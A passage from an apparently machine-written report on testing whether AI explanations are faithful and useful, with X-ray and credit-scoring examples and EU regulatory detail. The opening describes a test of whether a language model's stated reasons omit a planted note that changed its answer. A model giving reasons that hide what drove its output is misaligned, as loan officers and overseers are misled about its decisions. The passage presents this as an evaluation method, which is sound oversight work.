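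Real files also contain remarks like the planted hints. A referral letter may say "probably pneumonia", and a loan file may record that another bank refused the applicant. The bank can add a note of such a refusal to 200 test files and run the model several times on each file, with and without the note. If the note changes the model's most common recommendation in 40 files, and the stated reasons mention it in only 12 of those, the omission rate is 70 per cent. In that case, loan officers should not rely on the stated reasons.

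### Who should run the tests

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that someone with an interest in the result can make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless. A provider's own tests are therefore not enough when it benefits from a good result. The testers should not be supervised by the team that built or sells the system. They should choose the test cases, and they need access to the network as well as its explanations. A large bank could use its independent model validation staff, while a hospital that buys a system could ask for tests by an outside laboratory. Patients and loan applicants can't run these tests because they see only one explanation and have no access to the model.

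### A minimum test report

The AI Act sets no pass marks for explanations. The provider should choose its own, justify them and write them down before testing starts. The figures below are examples of what it might choose:

| Test | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | Rank correlation with the original below 0.2, and the top tenth of inputs overlaps by less than 15 per cent |
| Removal | The output changes clearly more than with a random order, for two ways of replacing inputs |
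| Repeated runs | Same main reasons in the same order in 95 of 100 runs |
| Small changes | Same main reasons, or coloured areas that overlap by more than half, in 90 per cent of pairs, with an investigation of the rest |
| Planted cue | The explanation marks the cue in 90 per cent of cases when the copy uses it, and in under 5 per cent when it doesn't |
| Expert outlines, for images | No pass mark; overlap and hit rate next to those of a second radiologist, with separate figures for correct and wrong flags |
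| Statements about what would have changed the result | Every one matches a rerun of the model |
| Stated reasons, for language models | The model mentions the planted note in 95 per cent of the cases in which it changed the answer |

The report should give each result separately for the groups that matter, such as women and men, applicants with short credit histories, patients with pacemakers, and scans from each make of scanner. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, which an overall average can hide. Small groups need extra cases because, even if the explanations for all 20 pacemaker patients in a test pass, the true failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 14 per cent.

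The report also has to identify the version of the network and its weights, the version of the explanation software, the reference group or baseline, the number of samples, the source and dates of the test cases, and who ran the tests. The provider should repeat the tests before it releases a retrained network. If the explanations fail only for one group, such as pacemaker patients, the provider should switch them off for that group and say so in the instructions for use.

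## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can describe a network accurately without helping a radiologist notice the network's mistakes. The device company and the bank can only find out whether an explanation helps by testing it with people, and they first have to decide what it is for. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or an organisation to understand and do.

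### What each person has to do

| Person | Task | Explanation needed | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Accept or reject a finding | Something to check on the image, and a list of conditions in which the network fails | She follows correct findings and rejects wrong ones |
| Loan officer | Override an estimate | The facts that raised it, and a way to rerun it with one corrected | He finds the false or missing fact |
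| Refused applicant | Correct an error or contest the refusal | The facts used, the one that decided the result, and how to object | She spots a false fact and knows which changes would not have helped |
| Patient | Decide whether to consent | What the software does, how often it is wrong, who checks it and what the alternative is | She can repeat these points in her own words |

A loan officer is useful because he may know things the network doesn't. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, gives the examples of a sudden change in income due to parental benefits and property that could serve as security. A ranking of 40 inputs won't lead him to either fact. He needs to see the income figure the network used to compare it with the file.

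There is less agreement about patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites some writers who doubt that patients will entrust their health to decisions nobody can trace, and others who expect patients to trust whatever their doctor recommends. To give consent, a patient needs to know how often the software misses a collapsed lung, whether a radiologist will read the image regardless, and whether she can say no. A coloured area on an X-ray is of little use for this. There is little evidence on how well patients understand the information they need for consent, and the medical experiments below all tested clinicians.

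### When more trust is no improvement

Suppose clinicians use a network on 100 images, and 80 of its readings are right. They answer a yes-or-no question, so rejecting a wrong reading gives the correct answer and rejecting a right one gives a mistake. The company then adds explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings followed | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
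| Wrong readings followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All readings followed | 82 | 94 |
| Correct final answers | 72 + 10 = 82 | 78 + 4 = 82 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |

Acceptance has risen from 82 to 94 per cent, and a survey would probably find that clinicians trust the network more. But the clinicians are no more accurate, and they now follow four in five of its wrong readings. Trust is warranted only if it depends on whether the output is right. Here it rose for both right and wrong readings, and more for the wrong ones.

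The unchanged accuracy is a coincidence of the network's error rate. If *p* is the share of readings that are right, *a* the share of right readings that clinicians follow and *b* the share of wrong ones they follow, then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

The explanations raised *a* from 0.9 to 0.975 and *b* from 0.5 to 0.8. At *p* = 0.8 the two effects cancel. If the network were right 95 per cent of the time, the same explanations would raise accuracy from 88 to about 94 per cent. If a new scanner cut *p* to 0.6, the explanations would lower accuracy from 74 to about 67 per cent. A company that tests explanations only while its network is working well could therefore find a real benefit, and the hospital would discover the harm after something had gone wrong.

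### Experiments with doctors

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model is biased. They recruited 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was responsible. Participants judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

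Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, but the 95 per cent range runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the gain could easily be chance. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

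The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Those highlights could have alerted participants to the bias, but the participants were not radiologists, who may be quicker to question why a pneumonia model has marked a bone.

A more informative explanation might help clinicians more than a highlighted area does. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features dermatologists look for, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlines them on the image. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three rounds, first alone, then with the system's diagnoses, then with its explanations as well.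 Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for melanomas and for harmless moles, was 66.2 per cent alone, 72.3 per cent with the diagnoses and 73.2 per cent with the explanations added. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12 per cent and their trust in the system by 18 per cent. They also followed more of its wrong diagnoses, 67.9 per cent with explanations and 63.0 per cent without, though that increase could be chance. This resembles the pattern in the worked case. The clinicians all saw the explanations last, on images they had already seen, so practice may account for some of the change.

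The same group later found a benefit in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, and their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent without explanations to 82.7 per cent with them. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This time the system was more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists didn't have to rate their trust and confidence as they worked. As before, they diagnosed the same images first without explanations and then with them.

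Language models can give doctors written reasoning for a diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked without help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

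That is the best result for explanations among these experiments, but it should be discounted somewhat because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its answers, from 15 right out of 20 to 16. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, although this also removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference. The reasoning also didn't clearly help radiologists catch errors. They followed about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses with it, and between 25 and 31 per cent without it. The list of five was worse, even though its format imitates good clinical practice. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

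Eye-tracking shows whether doctors look at an explanation at all. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen that recommended drug doses, some of them unsafe. The doctors looked at the screen much more when the advice was unsafe, but mostly at the advice itself, with no clear increase in attention to the four explanations beside it. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ratings were unrelated to how long they had looked at each one. With 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

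An explanation can also prompt the reader to check the image again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 X-rays, with advice that was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the image 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They rejected 56.5 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2 per cent. That difference in rejections is too small to show better diagnosis, and Han and colleagues don't claim that it does. The researchers also wrote the advice themselves, so the study didn't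 test whether the cards help people catch a real network's mistakes.

### What the reviews add up to

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase, and 23 of 34 reported better decisions. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of deliberately wrong outputs.

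Even the 23 positive results on decisions may not all show that explanations help, because some compare AI plus explanation with no AI at all. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent without AI to 88.5 per cent with the network's prediction and saliency maps. The prediction alone raised accuracy to 87.7 per cent, and adding the maps made no significant difference. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias.

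Only one of the stronger studies observed doctors in real time during their normal work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received a network's predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. They did not over-rely on the network, but a hospital would be paying for explanations that had no effect.

Other reviews are also inconclusive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that only 11 of 57 studies reported whether clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. Three of those 11 found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the system or showed a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Explanations can raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how clear and relevant they are, according to a systematic review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*.

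This evidence suggests that saliency maps will make doctors more comfortable, but that hospitals can't rely on them to catch errors. Explanations that name a feature doctors can check look more promising, though the gains so far are a few percentage points in laboratory studies.

### Loan officers and applicants

The evidence from lending is thinner, and much of it comes from volunteers acting as loan officers. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) asked participants to accept or reject eight loan requests after eight practice requests. Some had no AI, while others saw a prediction with its confidence, either alone or with one type of explanation: similar applicants, Shapley attributions, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. Counterfactuals improved participants' decisions, but attributions did not. Participants found counterfactuals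 harder to understand, which is a good reason not to choose an explanation by asking users which one they like.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each applicant's creditworthiness before they saw the AI's advice. They could then explore explanations on a dashboard or, in another group, ask for them in a conversation. The conversation group understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups still relied on it too much, and using a language model to make the conversation more natural increased this overreliance.

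A readable model can have the same weakness. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate flat prices using a simple formula that was either visible or hidden. People who could see the formula were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had more to take in. A bank that replaces its neural network with a points table should still test whether loan officers notice when the table is wrong.

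Experiments with bank staff are rarer. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's research service, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same service, adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it. The lab's earlier account (EU Policy Lab, 2024) describes the overseers as largely ignoring the advice. The two accounts are compatible if the professionals followed both systems equally rarely. Either way, human oversight did not filter out discrimination. The experiment compared recommendations, not explanations, so it does not show whether an officer would have objected on seeing that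 part-time work had lowered a woman's score.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a better outcome from a field experiment on lending, in which structured disagreement between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from corrections in cases where the two had disagreed, and overall approval standards did not shift. This supports having loan officers spend their time on disagreements instead of confirming every estimate.

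Very little is known about whether explanations help applicants. The finding that most SHAP lists on one credit dataset named no input that could reverse the refusal by itself came from calculations on models, so it doesn't show how many people would read such a list as advice and act on it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies that kind of misreading directly by showing people attributions, a counterfactual and a curve for one applicant, and looking at where they draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. The data come from home equity loans, but the researchers presented the task as a request for a higher credit card limit because participants didn't know the original product. A bank testing its explanations should also make sure that participants understand the product, since otherwise it can't tell whether the explanation or the loan confused them.

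In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants played loan applicants and submitted ten requests each, changing their age, income and other details to see how the system responded. Real applicants get one refusal and one letter, and have much more to lose. Someone who can submit ten requests may learn how the system works by experimenting but attribute that understanding to the explanation.

### Reducing over-reliance, and the price

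Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice is a partial remedy for over-reliance. A radiologist who has already written down "no collapsed lung" has to change her mind to follow a wrong flag. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Making them decide first, wait for the advice or request it reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In the loan study, over-reliance persisted even though participants judged first.

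The hospital's viewer could keep the coloured area hidden until the radiologist has recorded a finding. This would add little work, because the radiologists read every image anyway. Hiding the network's output would work less well at the bank. A loan officer receives only applications with estimates between 5 and 10 per cent, so he knows roughly what the estimate is before he opens the file. The bank could mix in some applications from outside that range, but loan officers would then have to review cases that it would otherwise decide automatically.

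**Showing uncertainty.** In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians' trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was not, although they could see the difference in confidence. In the loan study with eight requests, high confidence did increase reliance, which helps only if the system is more likely to be right when its confidence is high. Showing confidence also means that the company has to keep checking the figures against confirmed diagnoses and that radiologists have another number to read. But in the tests of two X-ray networks described earlier, the network's confidence separated correct flags from incorrect ones better than its saliency maps did, so a hospital that can fit only one of them on the screen should probably choose the confidence figure.

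Training users with a slide about automation bias is easy but probably useless. Practice on cases with known answers, including some the network got wrong, is more promising because people can learn where it fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, makes the general case for such learning, which is promising but still understudied. Hospitals would have to release doctors from clinical work and repeat the training whenever the network changed. Banks would find it harder to provide this practice because they learn the right answers late or never.

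Both studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found a safety benefit were designed to make clinicians think again. One added friction to using the AI, and the other presented contrasting explanations that argued opposite sides. Both approaches take longer. Contrasting explanations also bring back the problem of fidelity, because a persuasive case for the opposite diagnosis may be unrelated to what the network computed.

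### A test that a hospital or bank could run

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be aware of over-reliance, and a test can show whether that awareness changes what they do. The test design below is for the X-ray network, and its sizes are illustrative.

The participants are forty radiologists, from trainees to consultants, none of whom helped to develop the network. Experience matters, since the clinicians who knew the imaging technique best gained the most from explanations in the 2024 melanoma experiment.

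The test should use 80 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, including 20 that the network got wrong. These should be real errors, shown with the explanations the network produced for them, because an invented error may come with an unrealistically bad explanation. They should include misses, false alarms and errors caused by known shortcuts, such as relying on chest drains. Participants must not know how many errors there are. Han and colleagues also used errors in one in four cases, and spread them evenly so that nobody could guess the pattern.

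Each radiologist reads one set of 40 images with the network's findings alone and another set of 40 with explanations added. Each set includes ten wrong findings. Half of the radiologists start with explanations and half start without, and the groups swap image sets so that each set is read with and without explanations. This keeps practice and easy images from favouring either version. A smaller set read without AI would show whether the network itself helps.

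The main measure is over-reliance, the share of the network's wrong findings that readers follow. The others are the share of right findings they reject, their accuracy and their reading time. The hospital should report trust and satisfaction but not base its decision on them. It should also put the results into the accuracy formula twice, once with the network's usual error rate and once with a higher one, because the test's rate of one error in four is more than the hospital should expect in practice.

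Forty radiologists who each judge ten wrong findings with each version give 400 judgements per version. If over-reliance is near 50 per cent, this is enough to estimate the change in it to within about 7 percentage points. The real margin of error is wider because judgements by the same person or on the same image tend to be correlated.

The hospital fixes the number of participants in advance. After 20 radiologists have taken part, someone outside the team checks the results once and stops the test if the 99 per cent range for the change in over-reliance lies entirely above zero. At that stage, this requires a measured increase of about 13 points or more. The hospital does not stop early for good results or add participants after disappointing ones, since either would make a chance finding look real. At the end, it keeps the explanations only if accuracy has not fallen and the 95 per cent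 range rules out a rise in over-reliance of more than 10 points.

At a minute and a half per image, this takes two hours per radiologist, or 80 hours in total. For comparison, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* involved 38 doctors for about an hour each. Few hospitals could spare 40 radiologists, so the device company should run the full test across several hospitals and supply the results. A single hospital can still have ten of its own radiologists read the same cases to look for serious problems, but it shouldn't give much weight to small differences.

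After that, the hospital should try the explanations in daily work, as the emergency physicians' indifference suggests. It could switch them on in alternate weeks for three months and have a second radiologist review a sample of reports from weeks with and without them. If the review finds that a reader relied on the coloured area and made a serious miss, the hospital should switch the colour off until it knows why.

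The bank can use the same design with loan officers and past applications, but plant errors in the files instead of using the network's errors. For example, it can add a missed payment that never happened, remove a digit from an income, or record parental benefits as a permanent drop in pay. The bank then knows which errors the officers should find. It should compare results for male and female applicants, and count the good decisions that officers overturned as well as the bad ones.

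To test the refusal letter, the bank could recruit 200 people who have applied for credit before. Everyone receives the papers of an invented applicant. Half also get the full letter, and the other half get a bare list of reasons. The papers show that the applicant paid every bill in June, but both the letter and the list include a missed payment that month. The bank counts how many people notice the error and how many can work out how to get it corrected. It also asks them whether paying off her debts would have changed the decision, and what she should do next. With 100 people per version, a score of 80 per cent is accurate to within about 8 points. If most readers of the letter still think that paying off the debts would have changed the decision, the bank should rewrite the sentence about debts and test it on new people.

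## How notified bodies and financial supervisors check explanations

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the device company has to satisfy a notified body before it can sell the X-ray network. The notified body checks the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on interpretation and human oversight, as part of its assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. The bank, as the provider of its credit network, can do the assessment itself.

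The bank has to confirm that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows the network meets them too, and that its staff developed the network as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the network in the EU database, and nobody outside the bank has to read the file at this stage.

Once a bank uses a high-risk system directly in its financial services, the national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act under Article 74, although a country may choose another authority. A company that sells credit scores but is not a regulated financial firm will probably answer to a different authority from the banks that buy its scores.

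A bad explanation can therefore go undetected for longer in lending. A notified body may catch a misleading coloured area before any radiologist sees it, while a bank could send thousands of refusal letters with the wrong main reason before a supervisor opened the file.

### What notified bodies ask

Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of medical notified bodies, published a joint questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), to help manufacturers prepare their applications. It is voluntary and leaves the AI Act's own requirements to a later revision. For those requirements, manufacturers can consult MDCG's guidance, *Interplay between the MDR & IVDR and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This guidance is also non-binding, and MDCG plans to keep updating it.

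Team-NB and IG-NB ask several questions about the choice of model, including whether the manufacturer compared AI with other methods, whether the clinical benefit outweighs the additional risks, and why the manufacturer did not use a simpler, more interpretable model. The manufacturer can answer with the comparison in its technical file.

For models that use tabular data, the associations ask about three kinds of analysis: which inputs drove an individual result (feature attributions), how far those inputs would have to change to alter it (counterfactuals), and how the predictions depend on each input (dependence curves). They ask only whether the manufacturer "considers" such analyses, and they cite no law or standard in support.

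Image networks get less attention. One question is whether the manufacturer considers generating artificial inputs that strongly activate the model. If the artificial image that scored highest for a collapsed lung were full of tube-like lines, the manufacturer would have reason to suspect that its network relied on chest drains.

It is harder to determine how far the results depend on causal relationships. A saliency map can't show this, so the company should report its tests with edited images instead.

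The questionnaire has no question about whether an explanation matches the model. A manufacturer could answer every question while using Guided Backprop, a method whose maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights. The planned revision would be a good opportunity to correct this serious omission.

The questions about human use are better. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer tested if users understand the product's results, and if they check those results or trust them blindly. They also tell manufacturers to treat misunderstanding an explanation as a possible use error. The device company can answer the question about blind trust with the over-reliance results from its test with radiologists.

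Under the AI Act, a notified body gets access to the training and test data, can demand more tests, and must carry out suitable tests itself if it is not satisfied with the company's. It can ask for the trained network, including the weights, only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. In practice, the notified body will usually find it easier to have the company run the scrambling test and to examine the results closely.

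Notified bodies assess some medical devices by sampling. The Medical Device Regulation requires them to assess the technical file of at least one representative device in each category for class IIa devices, and in each group of similar devices for most class IIb devices. If a company sells several imaging products, an assessor may not have examined the explanations in all of them.

### How monitoring can reopen the question

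A certificate under the Medical Device Regulation lasts at most five years, and the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year. The manufacturer must collect evidence from hospitals throughout this period. Team-NB and IG-NB ask the manufacturer which results would make it reassess the balance of risks and benefits, and how it will notice changes in patients, scanners or the accepted way of diagnosing a disease.

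This monitoring should cover the explanations as well as the scores. In the invented instructions for the X-ray network, the coloured areas on two images of the same patient overlapped by more than half in 410 of 500 pairs, or 82 per cent. Suppose that on a hospital's new scanner they do so in only 130 of 200 pairs, or 65 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of 17 percentage points, which has a 95 per cent range of about 10 to 24. The company should switch off the colour for that scanner while it investigates, even if the scores are as accurate as before.

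A misleading explanation can also be a reportable incident. The Medical Device Regulation's definition of an incident includes both inadequate information from the manufacturer and use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. If a coloured area on the left lung drew a radiologist's attention away from a collapse on the right, and the patient came to serious harm, the manufacturer would have to consider whether it must report a serious incident. It could not dismiss the case just because a radiologist had signed the report.

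If correcting the fault changes the network significantly, the notified body may have to assess it again. For the same reason, Team-NB and IG-NB currently consider devices that keep learning in use certifiable only if the manufacturer keeps them within limits it has validated. Without those limits, the network could change in ways that the tests of its explanations did not cover.

The associations also ask whether predictions change the outcomes they predict. The X-ray network moves suspected collapsed lungs up the reading list, so those patients are treated sooner. If the company later trained a network on patient outcomes, that network could learn that obvious collapses are fairly harmless, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective.

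### Few assessors, and a single application

All 53 notified bodies designated under the EU's rules for medical devices and laboratory tests took part in a survey that Austria's public health institute published in February (GÖG, 2026). They have to assess everything from implants to software, and the AI Act adds a subject in which experienced assessors are scarce. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems threatening the original timetable.

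The July 2026 amendment lets an assessment body submit a single application and go through one procedure to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law such as the Medical Device Regulation. This application goes to the authorities and doesn't shorten the device company's own technical file. According to White & Case, certain notified bodies already designated under a product law may assess high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for designation under the AI Act.

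Faster designation should reduce the queue, but it won't give assessors the skill to recognise a saliency map that doesn't depend on the network's weights. The company should ask its notified body early whether it will be able to assess compliance with the AI Act in 2028 and who will examine the explanations. Device assessments often take more than a year, so an application in the spring of 2028 would be too late.

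### The European Central Bank's guide

Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some have permission to calculate part of the amount with their own models. The European Central Bank (ECB) explains how it interprets the rules for these models in a guide, which it revised in July 2025 to cover machine learning. The guide applies to the credit network only if the bank also uses the network's estimates in its capital calculation. According to the ECB (2025), machine learning models used for this purpose must be adequately explainable, and their performance must justify their complexity.

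iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), published by a risk consultancy, summarises the details. When a model is too complex to read directly, the bank should measure how much each input contributes, both overall and for individual borrowers. It should record why it chose its explanation method, where the method fails and which readers the explanations suit. It also has to keep the settings and random seeds needed to reproduce the model.

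Validators who are independent of the developers must review the explanation tools at least once a year, a check that the medical questionnaire lacks. A bank could use the removal and stability tests in this review, and would have to explain any failure to the validators.

The ECB also expects banks to treat a first move from traditional methods to machine learning as a material change, which needs its permission. A bank may therefore certify its own credit network under the AI Act and still have to wait for the ECB's permission before using it to calculate capital.

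The guidance on overrides fits less easily with the AI Act. iason report that changes to a model's inputs or estimates should be exceptional, and that frequent overrides may indicate a weak model. Staff should understand what drives the model and use suitable explanation tools before they override it. Under Article 14 of the Act, however, overseers must be able to disregard an output whenever they have good reason.

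The two can be reconciled if the bank studies its overrides instead of discouraging them, because a limit on overrides would hide the network's faults. Suppose loan officers lower the network's estimate of default risk for 1,500 applicants who then receive loans, from an average of 8 per cent (120 defaults) to 5 per cent (75 defaults). If 78 default, the officers had information that the network lacked. If most of their corrections concerned parental benefits, the bank should add data on those benefits to the network's inputs.

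A bank can pass the ECB's checks with an explanation that is not good enough for a refused applicant, because the ECB mainly checks whether the bank has enough capital. If the network overestimated the risk of everyone who works part-time, the bank would hold more capital than it needed, but it would also wrongly refuse some of them credit.

The ECB updated the guide again in June 2026. According to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a note by the consultancy Management Solutions, the ECB removed material on estimating how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw, but kept its expectations on machine learning.

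### Which banking rules count towards the AI Act

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and reported the results in a letter to the European Commission. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. It had already told banks, in its 2020 loan guidelines, to understand the models they use in credit decisions.

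The absence of contradictions does not mean that a bank which follows banking law complies with the Act. The Act accepts existing rules in place of some duties, lets banks combine others with their present procedures, and leaves the main explanation duties untouched:

| Duty | What the Act accepts from a bank | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, Article 17 | Compliance with banking governance rules, for most of the duty | Manage the risks the Act covers, monitor the system after launch and report serious incidents |
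| Monitoring as a deployer, Article 26 | Compliance with banking governance rules | Follow the instructions for use and appoint competent overseers |
| Risk management, Article 9 | Procedures combined with existing ones | Cover risks to applicants' rights as well as to the bank |
| Technical file and logs | Storage with its other banking records | Produce the contents the Act requires |
| Interpretation and oversight, Articles 13 and 14 | No substitute | Everything |
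| Fundamental rights assessment, Article 27 | Relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment | Cover whatever that assessment leaves out |
| Notice and explanation to applicants, Articles 26(11) and 86 | No banking governance rule; Article 86 gives way only to an equivalent right in other EU law | Notify applicants and answer their requests |

A bank's governance rules may satisfy the Act's requirement for written procedures and clear responsibilities, but a supervisor cannot infer from those rules that a loan officer can interpret an estimate of 7 per cent.

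Banks' practices may also lag behind their procedures. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few banks effectively adapting their data management standards to AI. This matters for explanations because even a faithful one misleads the applicant if the bank's data about her are wrong.

### Insurers

In August 2025, the European insurance authority, EIOPA (2025), issued an opinion on AI governance that covers explainability, human oversight, fairness and record-keeping. It is addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing insurance law. The opinion excludes systems that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*.

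The opinion therefore doesn't cover AI that prices an individual's health insurance, which has to meet the AI Act's requirements. It does cover motor insurance pricing and most claims handling. If an insurer uses AI to decide whether a policy pays for an operation, the supervisor can ask how the insurer explains the result, even though the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86. EIOPA plans further work on specific AI systems, and claims handling would be a sensible place to start because a wrong refusal can delay treatment.

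### Penalties

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines in the same way as for Article 50, at the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small firms. According to White & Case, the July 2026 amendment extends relief on penalties to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. The GDPR has no such rule for small firms, though its authorities must keep fines proportionate. The table applies the limits to a bank with a turnover of €2 billion and a small device company with €20 million:

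| Breach | Maximum | Bank | Device company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and deployer duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14 and 26 | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €200,000 |
| A person's rights under the GDPR, including the right to an explanation | €20 million or 4% | €80 million | €20 million |

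The penalty for misleading answers matters for explanations because a provider can easily choose a test that makes its explanation look good. If a notified body asked for all the removal tests on a saliency map and the provider sent only the one with the best result, the answer would be incomplete.

Article 99 does not list Article 86 among the duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine. Each EU country must set its own penalty for a deployer that refuses to explain a decision, so a bank's risk could vary by country. Countries also decide how far they can fine public bodies, including public hospitals.

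The authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, sometimes within 15 working days, and such an order can cost the provider more than a fine. A bank that had kept its points table for credit scoring up to date could use it to continue lending while it repaired the neural network.

### What authorities have done so far

No authority can yet fine a provider for breaching Article 13 of the AI Act, because the article applies from December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection authorities have already used the GDPR to act on poor explanations.

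In May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why an algorithm had rejected a credit card application. The applicant, who had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score, had asked for the reasons. The bank described its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered this person a poor risk. The commissioner concluded that the applicant could not meaningfully contest the decision without knowing the factors behind it. In setting the fine, the commissioner took into account that the bank had admitted the breach and begun to change its procedures.

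Hamburg's authority similarly fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for automatically refusing card applications from several customers with good credit without adequately explaining why. In 2019, Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to tell applicants about the logic of its automated decisions. The ombudsman also objected to the lender's upper age limit, saying that age alone does not show whether someone can repay.

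The two German companies had explained too little, which an authority can establish by reading the letters. Showing that a detailed and plausible letter gave the wrong reason would be much harder, because the authority would need the network, the applicant's data and someone able to rerun the decision.

Problems with medical explanations are less visible. A notified body can resolve them by questioning the manufacturer before it issues a certificate, and it must keep that correspondence confidential. An absence of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that assessors rarely find problems.

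### Records to have ready

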